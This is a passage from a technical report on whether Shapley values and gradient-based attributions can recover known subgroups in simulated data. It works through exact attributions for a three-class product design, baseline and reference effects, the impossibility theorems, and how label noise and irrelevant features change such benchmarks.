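
A simpler precaution is to take the truth from the data only when the model is nearly as accurate as possible. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true probabilities and can calculate the highest expected accuracy any classifier could achieve. Comparing the model's accuracy with this limit rules out models that failed to learn the task, whose attributions would reveal little about the method.

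Katakam applies a similar filter to individual cases, scoring only those that the network classified correctly, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. But a network can also classify a case correctly using other features. In the four-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, the model that uses only C and D is right in 95.5% of cases. Discarding the other 4.5% would leave only correct predictions, none of which used A or B.

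Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Doubling all the scores leaves the most likely class unchanged, so accuracy stays the same while every attribution doubles. A measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the labels would detect this.

The precaution is most reliable when features are independent and the researcher has not selected cases in a way that links them. If a model of such data gives the correct probabilities for every possible case, it computes the same function as the formula, so the Shapley values of those probabilities must be the same. Lin and Fukuyama's features meet this condition, though their trained models only approximate the probabilities. In SynthGauss, by contrast, an accurate model needs features outside the masks to locate a case's cluster.

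### What a scientist needs to know

A bank that has to tell an applicant why its model refused a loan needs to know what the model relied on, even if that was a misleading correlation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly take the truth from the model, which is the right standard for checking whether an attribution method describes a model.

A scientist looking for subtypes of a disease wants facts about patients. Suppose insulin production determines which treatment works, but a model predicts the diagnosis almost as well from body weight, which is correlated with insulin production. Attributions that correctly describe the model would then group the patients by weight, and a physician who relied on these groups could give some patients the wrong treatment. For this purpose it is fair to score the result against the true subgroups, as Schulz and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did,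 because the scientist misses a subgroup whether the model failed to learn it or the attribution method failed to show it.

A low score against the true subgroups doesn't show which step failed, but in a simulation the researcher can find out. The data-generating function is itself a model with known workings, so the researcher can compute attributions for it directly. If these separate the subgroups but the trained model's attributions don't, the problem is probably what the model learned. If even the data-generating function's attributions fail to separate the subgroups, a more accurate model won't help.

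## Which pathways Shapley values can tell apart

For Lin and Fukuyama's three-class design, we can calculate the attributions of the data-generating function by hand. These are what a perfect attribution method would return for a perfect classifier, with no training or sampling error. They separate the two pathways to Class 3, but the attributions towards Class 3 don't help to separate them.

### Exact values for the three-class design

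With the weak terms at zero, f₁ is 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂. Both features average zero, so revealing x₁ first changes the average score by 4x₁, and revealing it second changes the score by 4x₁ + 4x₁x₂. The Shapley value is the average of the two. The same steps give the other three values:

Towards Class 1: 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ for x₁, and 4x₂ + 2x₁x₂ for x₂

Towards Class 2: −4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ for x₁, and −4x₂ + 2x₁x₂ for x₂

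The score for Class 3 is fixed at 0, so its attributions are all zero.

| Case | Class | x₁ towards Class 1 | x₂ towards Class 1 | x₁ towards Class 2 | x₂ towards Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 3 | −6 | −30 | −30 | −6 |
| (−3, 3) | 3 | −30 | −6 | −6 | −30 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| (−3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |

The two Class 3 cases differ by 24 in each of the four columns, so they are 48 apart in attribution space. Each is about 80 away from both the Class 1 case and the Class 2 case.

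Every number in the first two rows is the sum of −18 from the product term and either 12 or −12 from the separate terms. The product term creates the two pathways, but all of the distance between them comes from the separate terms, which supply only 19% of the variance of the main terms.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains that SHAP interaction values, a variant of SHAP, split each Shapley value into a main effect and pairwise interactions. The main effects of x₁ and x₂ towards Class 1 are 12 and −12 on one pathway and −12 and 12 on the other, while the interaction is −36 on both.

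Smaller separate coefficients therefore make the subgroups harder to find. Reducing them from 4 to 1 would make Class 3 fit its two quadrants better, as calculated earlier, but it would also shrink the distance between (3, −3) and (−3, 3) from 48 to 12. Their distance from the Class 1 case would fall only from 80 to 72.

### Attributions towards Class 3 alone

In this design, looking only at attributions towards Class 3 would hide the subgroups completely, although it is a reasonable way to investigate why cases are in that class. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ swaps f₁ and f₂, which leaves the probability of Class 3, 1 / (1 + exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)), unchanged.

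The Shapley values of this probability must then be the same too. Let g be any output that does not change when every feature reverses its sign, and suppose that each combination of feature values is as likely as its mirror image. If the features in S are known and the rest, R, are unknown, the average output for the mirrored case is

average of g(−x_S, X_R) = average of g(x_S, −X_R) = average of g(x_S, X_R)

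The first step reverses every sign, which leaves g unchanged. The second uses the fact that X_R and −X_R are equally likely. The average output for every set S is therefore the same in both cases, and so are the Shapley values, which depend only on these averages. More data, a better model or more exact software would not help tell the two cases apart.

The simplest check uses ideal quadrants, where each case belongs to its class with probability 1. Class 3 covers half the square, so its average probability is 1/2. Knowing the sign of one feature leaves the probability at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. The feature added second therefore gets the full 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4 on both pathways.

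Class 1 has an average probability of 1/4. For a case with x₁ positive and x₂ negative, revealing x₁ first raises this to 1/2, and revealing x₂ then lowers it to 0. In the other order, x₂ lowers it to 0 and x₁ changes nothing. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/8 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂.

| Pathway | x₁ and x₂ towards Class 1 | x₁ and x₂ towards Class 2 | x₁ and x₂ towards Class 3 |
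|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ positive, x₂ negative | 1/8, −3/8 | −3/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁ negative, x₂ positive | −3/8, 1/8 | 1/8, −3/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Lin and Fukuyama cluster the attributions for all three classes together. Their four groups depend on this choice, although including either Class 1 or Class 2 would be enough to produce them. One plot in their 2025 paper shows only two classes at a time, but the pathways remain distinct because any two of the three classes include Class 1 or Class 2.

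### A yes-or-no version

Many medical questions have only two answers, such as ill or healthy, and then there is no third class to help. Suppose that the log-odds of illness are

−4x₁x₂

so that people are ill when the two features have opposite signs. There are again two pathways. Each feature's Shapley value is −2x₁x₂, which is 18 for both features at (3, −3) and 18 for both at (−3, 3). The two pathways coincide exactly. In fact, every case has equal attributions for x₁ and x₂, so all the cases lie on a single line in attribution space, and a case's position on the line shows only its predicted log-odds.

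Merging Classes 1 and 2 of the published design would have the same effect. The log-odds of Class 3 against the other two combined are −ln(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)), which also stays the same when both signs reverse.

Yes-or-no outcomes do not always cause this problem. In the earlier example of two gene variants, either of which causes a disease, people with only variant A and people with only variant B had different attributions because each variant raises the risk by itself. In the product problem, neither feature has any effect on average. Adding a main effect of 0.5x₁ to the log-odds would create a small difference, giving x₁ an attribution of 19.5 at (3, −3) and 16.5 at (−3, 3).

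An uneven population also breaks the tie. If x₁ averages 1 instead of 0 and the formula stays the same, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are 12 and 24 at (3, −3), and 24 and 12 at (−3, 3). The tie in a perfectly symmetrical population is therefore a limiting case, but the separation would be small in a nearly symmetrical one.

In one of their tests of L2X, Chen and colleagues used ten independent standard normal features and a label that depends only on the product X₁X₂. SHAP was one of the three best methods on this test, with L2X and DeepLIFT. But the score was the median rank of the two important features, and SHAP can rank both features at the top while giving the two pathways the same attributions. A good score therefore shows that a method finds the right features, but not that it can tell apart subgroups that share them.

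### Gradients and the choice of baseline

The log-odds −4x₁x₂ has gradient −4x₂ with respect to x₁ and −4x₁ with respect to x₂, so gradient × input attributes −4x₁x₂ to each feature. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the average gradient with respect to x₁ between the baseline and the case is −2x₂. Multiplying this by x₁ gives −2x₁x₂. The attribution to x₂ is the same, and both equal the Shapley values.

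| Method | x₁ and x₂ at (3, −3) | x₁ and x₂ at (−3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 18, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 18, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Gradient × input | 36, 36 | 36, 36 |
| Gradient | 12, −12 | −12, 12 |

Only the plain gradient separates the pathways. A small increase in x₁ raises the log-odds at (3, −3) and lowers them at (−3, 3). Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value removes this information, because both change sign between the pathways, so their product keeps the same sign.

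*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) calls these two kinds of behaviour invariance and equivariance. When a change to the input leaves a model's output the same, an invariant explanation also stays the same, while an equivariant explanation changes along with the input. The paper measures departures from each property as a lack of robustness. For the product problem, Shapley values are perfectly invariant and gradients are perfectly equivariant. The invariance that makes Shapley values robust by this measure also prevents them from separating the pathways in this problem.

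Gradient × input and integrated gradients fail here partly because zero is the centre of the data. Suppose a researcher records both features on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5 and adjusts the model to keep its predictions the same. The case (3, −3) becomes (8, 2), and (−3, 3) becomes (2, 8). Gradient × input then gives 96 and −24 on the first pathway and −24 and 96 on the second. Integrated gradients from the new zero give 128 and 8 on the first and 8 and 128 on the second. Both methods now separate the pathways, although the cases and predictions are the same.

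*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same dependence with handwritten digits. It compares two networks that make the same predictions, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different explanations for the two networks, while plain gradients gave the same one. Integrated gradients also gave the same explanation for both networks when the baseline was a black image in each coding. Anyone reporting a benchmark result for either method therefore needs to state the baseline.

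Gradients also have a drawback for finding subgroups. In the product problem, they are the raw values of x₁ and x₂, swapped and multiplied by −4. They drop the irrelevant features and preserve the difference between the pathways, but they are spread as evenly as the raw features. Attributions can therefore distinguish the pathways without forming separate clusters.

### Clustering local coefficients

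The gradient result suggests clustering cases by a model's slopes instead of its Shapley values. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) propose a method of this kind in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*. They fit a separate linear model, the "student", for each case, with guidance from a flexible model such as XGBoost, the "teacher". They then cluster the cases by the students' coefficients.

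They tried this on breast tumour samples from 536 patients, predicting the activity of the gene BRCA1 from that of 17,322 other genes. They clustered the 215 test-set patients into five groups, whose local models relied on partly different genes. To reduce the influence of chance, they refitted every local model 100 times with small random disturbances and grouped patients who repeatedly fell into the same cluster.

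The method might still miss the pathways in the product problem because of how it defines "local". Each student learns mainly from training cases for which the teacher makes a similar prediction, even if their features are very different. The weight of a training case is proportional to

exp( −(difference between the two predictions)² / variance of the predictions )

The cases (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both have predicted log-odds of 36, so each training case has the same weight in both of their students. The weighted data alone would therefore produce identical coefficients for both. In a large sample these coefficients would be close to zero, because the opposite slopes of the two pathways cancel.

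The method also adds the teacher's prediction for each student's own case as an extra data point in that student's fit, which could restore some of the difference. This point pulls the fitted line towards that case. It differs between the two pathways, so it pulls their coefficients in opposite directions. The size of this effect depends on the point's weight and on the lasso, a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

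Craig and colleagues found a related weakness in their own simulation. The formula for the response, apart from random noise, was

x₁ + x₂ + (2 + x₁ − x₂)x₃

The true local coefficients are the gradients, which are 1 + x₃ for x₁, 1 − x₃ for x₂ and 2 + x₁ − x₂ for x₃. Across seven combinations of sample size, number of features and noise, the correlation between fitted and true coefficients was 0.63 to 0.79 for x₁ and x₂, but only 0.14 to 0.34 for x₃. Craig and colleagues explain that x₁ − x₂ affects the response only through its interaction with x₃. Cases with very different values of x₁ − x₂ can therefore have similar predictions, and each student learns roughly their average coefficient. They conclude that the definition of "local" determines which differences between cases the method can show.

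### Reading attributions beside raw values

A simpler remedy is to look at the raw feature values again after computing the attributions. According to Lin and Fukuyama, SHAP values show which features drive a prediction, and raw values show how. In the product problem, an exact method would give large attributions to x₁ and x₂ and zero to irrelevant features. A plot of x₁ against x₂ for the people predicted to be ill would then show them in two opposite corners.

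The raw values have to be plotted for individual cases. Lin and Fukuyama compared average raw values, but they did so for clusters that the attributions had already separated. If one cluster contains both pathways in equal numbers, x₁ and x₂ both average about zero, and a table of averages shows nothing unusual.

Splitting the attributions into main effects and interactions would not replace this step, because in the product problem the main effects are zero and the interaction is 36 on both pathways. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* similarly points out that a negative interaction value does not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off.

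### Why class scores need a reference

The exact values for the three-class design depend on the convention that the score for Class 3 is always 0. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the features. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that such an addition can change the gradients of the scores arbitrarily, and they conclude that a single class's score and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

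*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. Its modified network makes the same predictions as the original, but the scores before softmax depend strongly on one corner of the network's final feature map. The modification radically changes the heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. Heat maps based on the final probabilities stay the same.

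Adding the same term to every class score can also create a false separation between pathways. In the three-class design, adding 4x₁ to every score changes no prediction, but the attribution of x₁ towards Class 3 becomes 12 at (3, −3) and −12 at (−3, 3), so the Class 3 attributions alone appear to distinguish the pathways. A researcher who saw this in a trained model might wrongly conclude that x₁ affects the probability of Class 3 differently on the two pathways.

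Even sensible references give different distances. The next table, worked here, compares three of them.

| Reference | Distance between (3, −3) and (−3, 3) | Distance between (3, −3) and the Class 1 case (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3 score fixed at 0 | 48.0 | 79.6 |
| Class 1 score fixed at 0 | 75.9 | 84.9 |
| Average of the three scores fixed at 0 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

The probabilities are identical in all three rows, but the distances differ. In the first row, the two pathways look much closer to each other than to Class 1, while in the other two rows they look nearly as far from each other as from Class 1. A clustering method that relies on distances could therefore return different groups. Fixing one class at 0 also treats that class differently from the others, so the average is the better default when no class is a natural point of comparison.

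Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, offer a more formal solution. They argue that computing Shapley values one class at a time ignores what matters in a set of probabilities, which is their size relative to one another. Their method describes three probabilities by two log-ratios:

(1/√2) ln(p₁ / p₂) and √(2/3) ln(√(p₁p₂) / p₃)

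A term added to all the scores cancels in both ratios. Noé and colleagues prove that only their version of the Shapley value keeps the usual properties of linearity, symmetry and additivity in this space. Distances between attributions are the same as in the last row of the table.

These ratios suit Lin and Fukuyama's design particularly well. The logarithm in the first ratio is 8(x₁ + x₂), and the one in the second is 4x₁x₂. The attributions of x₁ and x₂ are then:

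| Case | Class 1 against Class 2 | Class 3 against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 17.0, −17.0 | −14.7, −14.7 |
| (−3, 3) | −17.0, 17.0 | −14.7, −14.7 |

Negative numbers in the last column favour Class 3. The comparison that determines whether a case is in Class 3 is the same on both pathways. The pathways differ in the comparison between Class 1 and Class 2, where x₁ and x₂ have opposite effects that cancel out.

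The "true attribution" for a class score is therefore incomplete unless the reference is stated. Probabilities do not have this ambiguity, but by the sign-reversal argument, Shapley values of the Class 3 probability cannot separate the pathways either.

### The impossibility theorems

In the yes-or-no problem, x₁ has an attribution of 18 on both pathways, although increasing x₁ raises the log-odds on one and lowers them on the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about how an attribution can differ from the effect of changing a feature.

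Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They call a method complete if it is additive, with the average prediction taken over a chosen baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

In these theorems, a user sees the attributions for one case and wants to know how the output would change if a feature moved within some interval around its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline includes some values outside the interval, which is nearly always true. They also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

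They then prove that for any behaviour inside the interval and any number, some possible model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its attribution. For example, in a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the prediction for a case is 0.5 and rises as the feature increases. Changing the model only outside the interval leaves the slope at the case the same, but can move the average prediction to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, which makes the attribution 0.3, 0 or −0.4.

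Therefore, no test based only on the attributions can reliably distinguish, for example, a rising output from a falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a test's reliability by its sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which it answers correctly when each of the two possibilities is true. In the worst case over all possible models, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

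A worst case may be rare, so they also study an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so that its average square is 0.75, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens for 31% of models.

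Their experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. This is consistent with the theorems, because a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change.

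Bilodeau and colleagues show that models with different behaviour can give the same attribution for a single case. In the product problem, one known model gives two cases the same attribution although it responds to them in opposite ways. This requires only a symmetrical formula and population, not a rich set of models. The problem also affects gradient × input, which the theorems do not cover because its attributions are not complete. At (3, −3), they add up to 72, twice the log-odds.

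*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also finds limits for simple functions, and contrasts them with the complex functions that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. It proves that attributions to single features can fail with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. Group attributions would not help to separate the pathways here, because the pair x₁ and x₂ would get the full 36 in both cases.

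The theorems concern what a user can infer from the attributions of a single case when the model could be almost anything. They don't show that clustering attributions must fail, because clustering compares many cases under the same model. In the three-class design, the exact attributions distinguish the pathways.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The product problem needs only one extra evaluation per case to tell the pathways apart, because raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the log-odds from 36 to 37.2 at (3, −3) but lowers them from 36 to 34.8 at (−3, 3).

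## How label noise and weak features change the test

The exact attributions calculated so far assume a perfect model, and noisy data move a trained model further from that ideal. Researchers use the word "noise" for three things. The first is the randomness in labels drawn from class probabilities, where a case with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets one of the less likely labels three times in ten. The second is the error researchers add afterwards by giving a fixed share of cases a wrong class. The third is a feature that has little or no effect on the label. A model can use such a feature to fit wrong labels, even though the feature didn't cause the errors.

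### How noisy the three-class design is

Lin and Fukuyama add label noise by drawing labels from the softmax probabilities, but their scores are so large that this adds very little noise. The following calculation, done for this report with the weak terms set to zero, estimates how many cases even a perfect classifier would get wrong.

Near most boundaries only two classes are likely. If the log-odds between them are d, the best classifier picks the likelier class and is wrong with probability

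1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

This is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.12 where the log-odds are 2 and 0.002 where they are 6. Suppose the log-odds change by s per unit of distance along a line across the boundary. The error along that line adds up to

2 ln 2 / s

One arm of the boundary between Class 1 and Class 3 runs just below the x₁ axis, from the centre of the square to its right-hand edge. Along a vertical line across this arm, f₁ changes by 4(1 + x₁) per unit. Integrating 1 / (4(1 + x₁)) from 0 to 5 gives (ln 6)/4, so the arm contributes

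2 ln 2 × (ln 6)/4 = 0.62

There are four such arms, which contribute 2.48 in total. The square has area 100, so the error is about 2.5%.

This estimate is slightly too high because the formula counts some of the error at the centre, where the arms meet, more than once. Numerical integration of the softmax probabilities gives about 2.2%. A perfect classifier would score about 98%, getting only about 10 of the 450 test labels wrong. The published neural network scored 96%, close to this limit, so the experiment hardly tests how noise affects the method.

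Dividing every coefficient, including the weak ones, by the same number adds label noise without moving any boundary. The true groups therefore stay the same, but unexpected labels occur farther from the boundaries.

| Coefficients | Error from the boundary formula | Error from numerical integration |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Divided by 2 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Divided by 4 | 9.9% | 8% |

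Reducing all the coefficients by the same factor therefore makes the labels noisier. The exact log-odds attributions shrink by that factor too, so the ratios of distances between cases stay the same. If a clustering finds fewer groups at a noisier setting, the attribution formula is not the cause.

### What flipped labels do to attributions

Suppose a researcher gives a fraction e of the cases a wrong label, chosen evenly from the other two classes. A case that had probability p of belonging to a class now gets that label with probability

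(1 − e)p + (e/2)(1 − p) = e/2 + (1 − 1.5e)p

The constant e/2 is the same for every case, so it drops out of the Shapley values, which measure differences from the average. Flipping labels therefore multiplies every probability attribution of an ideal model by 1 − 1.5e. At a flip rate of 10%, each attribution shrinks to 85% of its original size. The direction of each attribution vector doesn't change, so the groups keep their shape. The attributions are all zero only when e is two thirds, because every label is then equally likely for every case.

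With two classes, the factor is 1 minus the sum of the two classes' flip rates. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that this sum is less than 1. If the sum were greater than 1, the factor would be negative and every attribution would point towards the wrong class.

Label flips change the distribution of log-odds attributions as well as their size. In a two-class problem with 5% flips, no case has a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the log-odds stay within ±ln 19, or ±2.94. In the yes-or-no product problem, the log-odds were 36 at (3, −3) and 4 at (1, −1). With 5% flips they become 2.94 and 2.65. More than four fifths of all cases are then within about 10% of the limit, and the attributions, which were spread smoothly before, form two tight clumps, one for each class. A clustering method could therefore find cleaner groups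 after the flips than before, although the two pathways to illness still coincide.

In the three-class design, the two pathways to Class 3 remain separate when 5% of labels are flipped. With these flips, the log-odds of the right class against a wrong one cannot exceed ln(0.95/0.025) = 3.64. If each class fills its ideal quadrants, the exact attributions for the two pathways are 3.6 apart and 6.0 from those for Class 1. Without flips, the distances at (3, −3) were 48 and 80, which have the same ratio.

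### Why estimation error matters more

Flips shrink the differences between groups, but they increase the error in a trained model's estimates. Suppose a model estimates a class's probability in some region from the n training cases there. If the region belongs to that class, the true probability after flipping is 1 − e, and the estimate has a standard deviation of

√( e(1 − e) / n )

Without flips this is zero. The model has to detect a difference of 1 − 1.5e between a region that belongs to the class and one that doesn't. The third column of the next table, calculated for this report, gives the number of cases needed to keep the standard deviation to a tenth of that difference.

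| Flip rate | Relative size of probability attributions, three classes | Training cases needed per region | Largest log-odds, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.925 | 6 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 13 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 33 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 70 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 150 | 0.41 |

Lin and Fukuyama trained on 1,050 cases, of which about 195 belong to each pathway to Class 3. By this measure, 195 cases are enough for about 30 regions when 5% of labels are flipped, but for only one when 40% are. At 40%, a model could still learn roughly where each pathway lies, but not the curve of its boundary. Four times as many cases would halve the standard deviation.

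A flexible model can also memorise the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes an image classifier trained with 20% of its labels flipped. Its accuracy at predicting the flipped labels first fell, as it learned the real pattern, and then rose to 100% as it memorised them. The attributions of such a network may therefore depend on when training stops.

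On the two nonlinear problems, Katakam's networks fitted their training labels perfectly but got roughly 15% of test cases wrong. He argues that these errors reflect unavoidable noise because the training fit was perfect. But the training labels included random errors, and a network that has memorised them would do worse than an ideal model on new cases.

Flipped labels may also change which features a model uses. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports on image models trained at five noise levels, with 20% to 100% of labels assigned at random. At higher noise levels, the models no longer relied more on robust visual signals than on less robust ones. The shrinkage factor 1 − 1.5e does not capture such a change, because it describes a model that fits the noisy probabilities exactly.

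### Noise that depends on a feature

Labelling errors in real data are rarely spread evenly. A blurry X-ray, for example, is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a clear one. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares ten repetitions of two labelling processes. Uniform noise did not concentrate on particular cases, while errors generated with a language model repeatedly fell on the same ones.

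Label errors that depend on a feature become signal, because a classifier learns to predict the recorded label rather than the true one. In a simple example, half of a population is ill, and a blood test perfectly distinguishes ill people from healthy people. One person in five attends Clinic B, regardless of health, and Clinic B records 30% of its ill patients as healthy. An ideal model of the recorded diagnoses outputs 0.7 for ill patients at Clinic B, 1 for ill patients elsewhere and 0 for healthy people. Its average output is 0.47.

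| Ill patients | Model output | Attribution of blood test | Attribution of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At other clinics | 1 | 0.485 | 0.045 |
| At Clinic B | 0.7 | 0.41 | −0.18 |

The ill patients form two groups, although only one pathway leads to the illness. Only 3% of labels are wrong, and the same number of errors spread evenly over the population would not have split the patients. The model and its attributions are both correct, but a researcher who scored the clusters against the designed pathways would count the split as an error. A researcher studying real patients might mistake Clinic B's record-keeping for a subtype of the disease.

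Softmax sampling also produces more unexpected labels in some places than in others, but this does not create extra groups, because the designer's formula already contains those probabilities. With other kinds of noise, the designer needs to know what caused each error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) introduces a method that damages the input and then collects labels for the damaged version. For example, it thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the open top begins to fill in, which makes it clear why a voter might misread it. In a tabular simulation, the designer can write the flip rate as a formula and calculate exact attributions for the resulting probabilities.

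### Irrelevant features as a detection floor

In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) divided simulated features into informative, redundant and nuisance ones. They proposed using the nuisance features, random numbers that play no part in the labels, as a benchmark. If a feature gets less importance than a random one, the analyst should examine it further and perhaps remove it.

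An irrelevant feature can get a small nonzero coefficient even on an easy problem. In the simplest test, the label depended only on whether x₁ was above a threshold, and no labels were flipped. A logistic model trained on 700 cases still gave the irrelevant x₂ a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 11.98 for x₁.

A weak feature stands out only if its importance exceeds the largest importance that estimation error gives to any irrelevant feature. This floor rises with the number of irrelevant features. If estimation error draws their importances from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the largest absolute importance has a median of 0.67σ with one irrelevant feature, 1.83σ with ten and 2.70σ with 100. The share of total attribution that goes to irrelevant features, which Katakam reports, also rises as a researcher adds more of them, even if each one's attribution stays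 small.

Small samples also make relevant features harder to tell from irrelevant ones. Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri (2022), in *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection*, built a data set with 100 yes-or-no features. The label is positive if features 1 and 2 are both on or features 3 and 4 are both on, which gives two pathways to a positive label. Four more features are negations of these four. With 50 cases, a method that repeatedly discards the least useful feature gave six of these eight features a median rank in the top ten. With 20 cases, only one remained there. The study tested feature selection and did not try to recover the two pathways.

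In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) added between 100 and 4,000 random features to measurements of 60 cell samples, half of them infected with influenza. For each number of added features, they trained ten pairs of networks and compared the SHAP rankings of the original features with and without the additions. Agreement fell steadily as they added features. In one set of networks, accuracy on the test samples stayed nearly perfect while the rankings changed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The true ranking is unknown, so the experiment measures consistency, not correctness. Rankings also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

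Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added up to ten random features for every real one and retrained their models. SHAP assigned a larger share of the total attribution to the random features in cases where the model was uncertain because it had too little relevant data. They take this as evidence that SHAP is less faithful in those cases. However, part of the effect may be arithmetic. If the real features have small attributions near a boundary, the random ones make up a larger share of the total even if their own attributions are no larger.

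Lin and Fukuyama's design has no irrelevant features to provide a floor, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. In the 2025 experiment, they also tried a finer clustering, which split Class 1 into two groups that differed mainly in one weak feature (x₉ in the numbering used here). They present this split as a sign that the method can detect a small effect without losing the main groups. But x₉ enters the formula only as its value multiplied by a coefficient, so its exact attributions are spread evenly, with no gap. With a few irrelevant features in the data, they could have checked whether the clustering also split the class on a feature with no effect.

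### Experiments that vary the noise

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, flipped 0, 25 or 50% of the labels in 24 data sets of 1,000 cases with two features each. Half of the data sets followed the XOR rule, which gives a positive label when exactly one feature is on. The others followed NOT, which depends only on x₁. The table gives the results for a decision tree when the features were uncorrelated. The importances are based on how much each feature improved the tree's splits.

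| Rule | Flips | Accuracy | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| XOR | 25% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| XOR | 50% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| NOT | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| NOT | 25% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| NOT | 50% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Flipping a quarter of the labels hardly changed the importances, as expected from the shrinkage formula, because the importances are always scaled to sum to 1. When half the labels are flipped, the labels are random and the tree's importances reflect only chance patterns. The importances still sum to 1, so they cannot show that there is nothing to explain.

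Ayad and colleagues also compared six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME. Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction along a case's path through each tree, was the most sensitive to noise. LIME and a similar method were the least sensitive, but they gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature in the NOT data, so their stability is only weak evidence in their favor.

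The study also defines true importance incorrectly for noisy XOR data. It sets each feature's importance to 0.5 multiplied by the flip rate, e, so importance grows as the labels become less informative. It should instead multiply 0.5 by 1 − 2e, which gives an importance of 0.25 at 25% flips and zero at 50%. The mistake affects the size of the true importances but not the ratio between the two features.

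Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN, a model pre-trained on synthetic tables that can classify a new table without further training. They used 6,000 cases with two informative and 14 random features, and flipped up to 35% of the labels. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one, did not decline. They must have scored it against clean labels, because with balanced classes even a perfect ranking would have an AUC of only 0.65 against labels flipped at that rate. The two informative features ranked highest throughout, but this ranking came from the model's internal attention weights, not from SHAP.

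*AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, a simulation study, flips 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of labels and checks whether the most important feature stays the same. It balances the flips so that 20% of cases are positive at every level. Unbalanced flips of 20% of labels would have raised that share to 32%, so any change in the ranking could have come from the new class balance.

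*Unveiling Population Heterogeneity in Health Risks Posed by Environmental Hazards* (2025) contains the experiment closest to subgroup recovery. In a simulated population with a known vulnerable group, a neural network identifies a smaller share of that group as measurement noise increases. The paper warns that clusters within the group may then also be wrong. But the noise is in the measurements, not the labels, and the method clusters features and a learned risk index instead of attributions.

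None of these experiments measures whether clustered attributions still recover known pathways as label noise increases.

### A noise schedule for a benchmark

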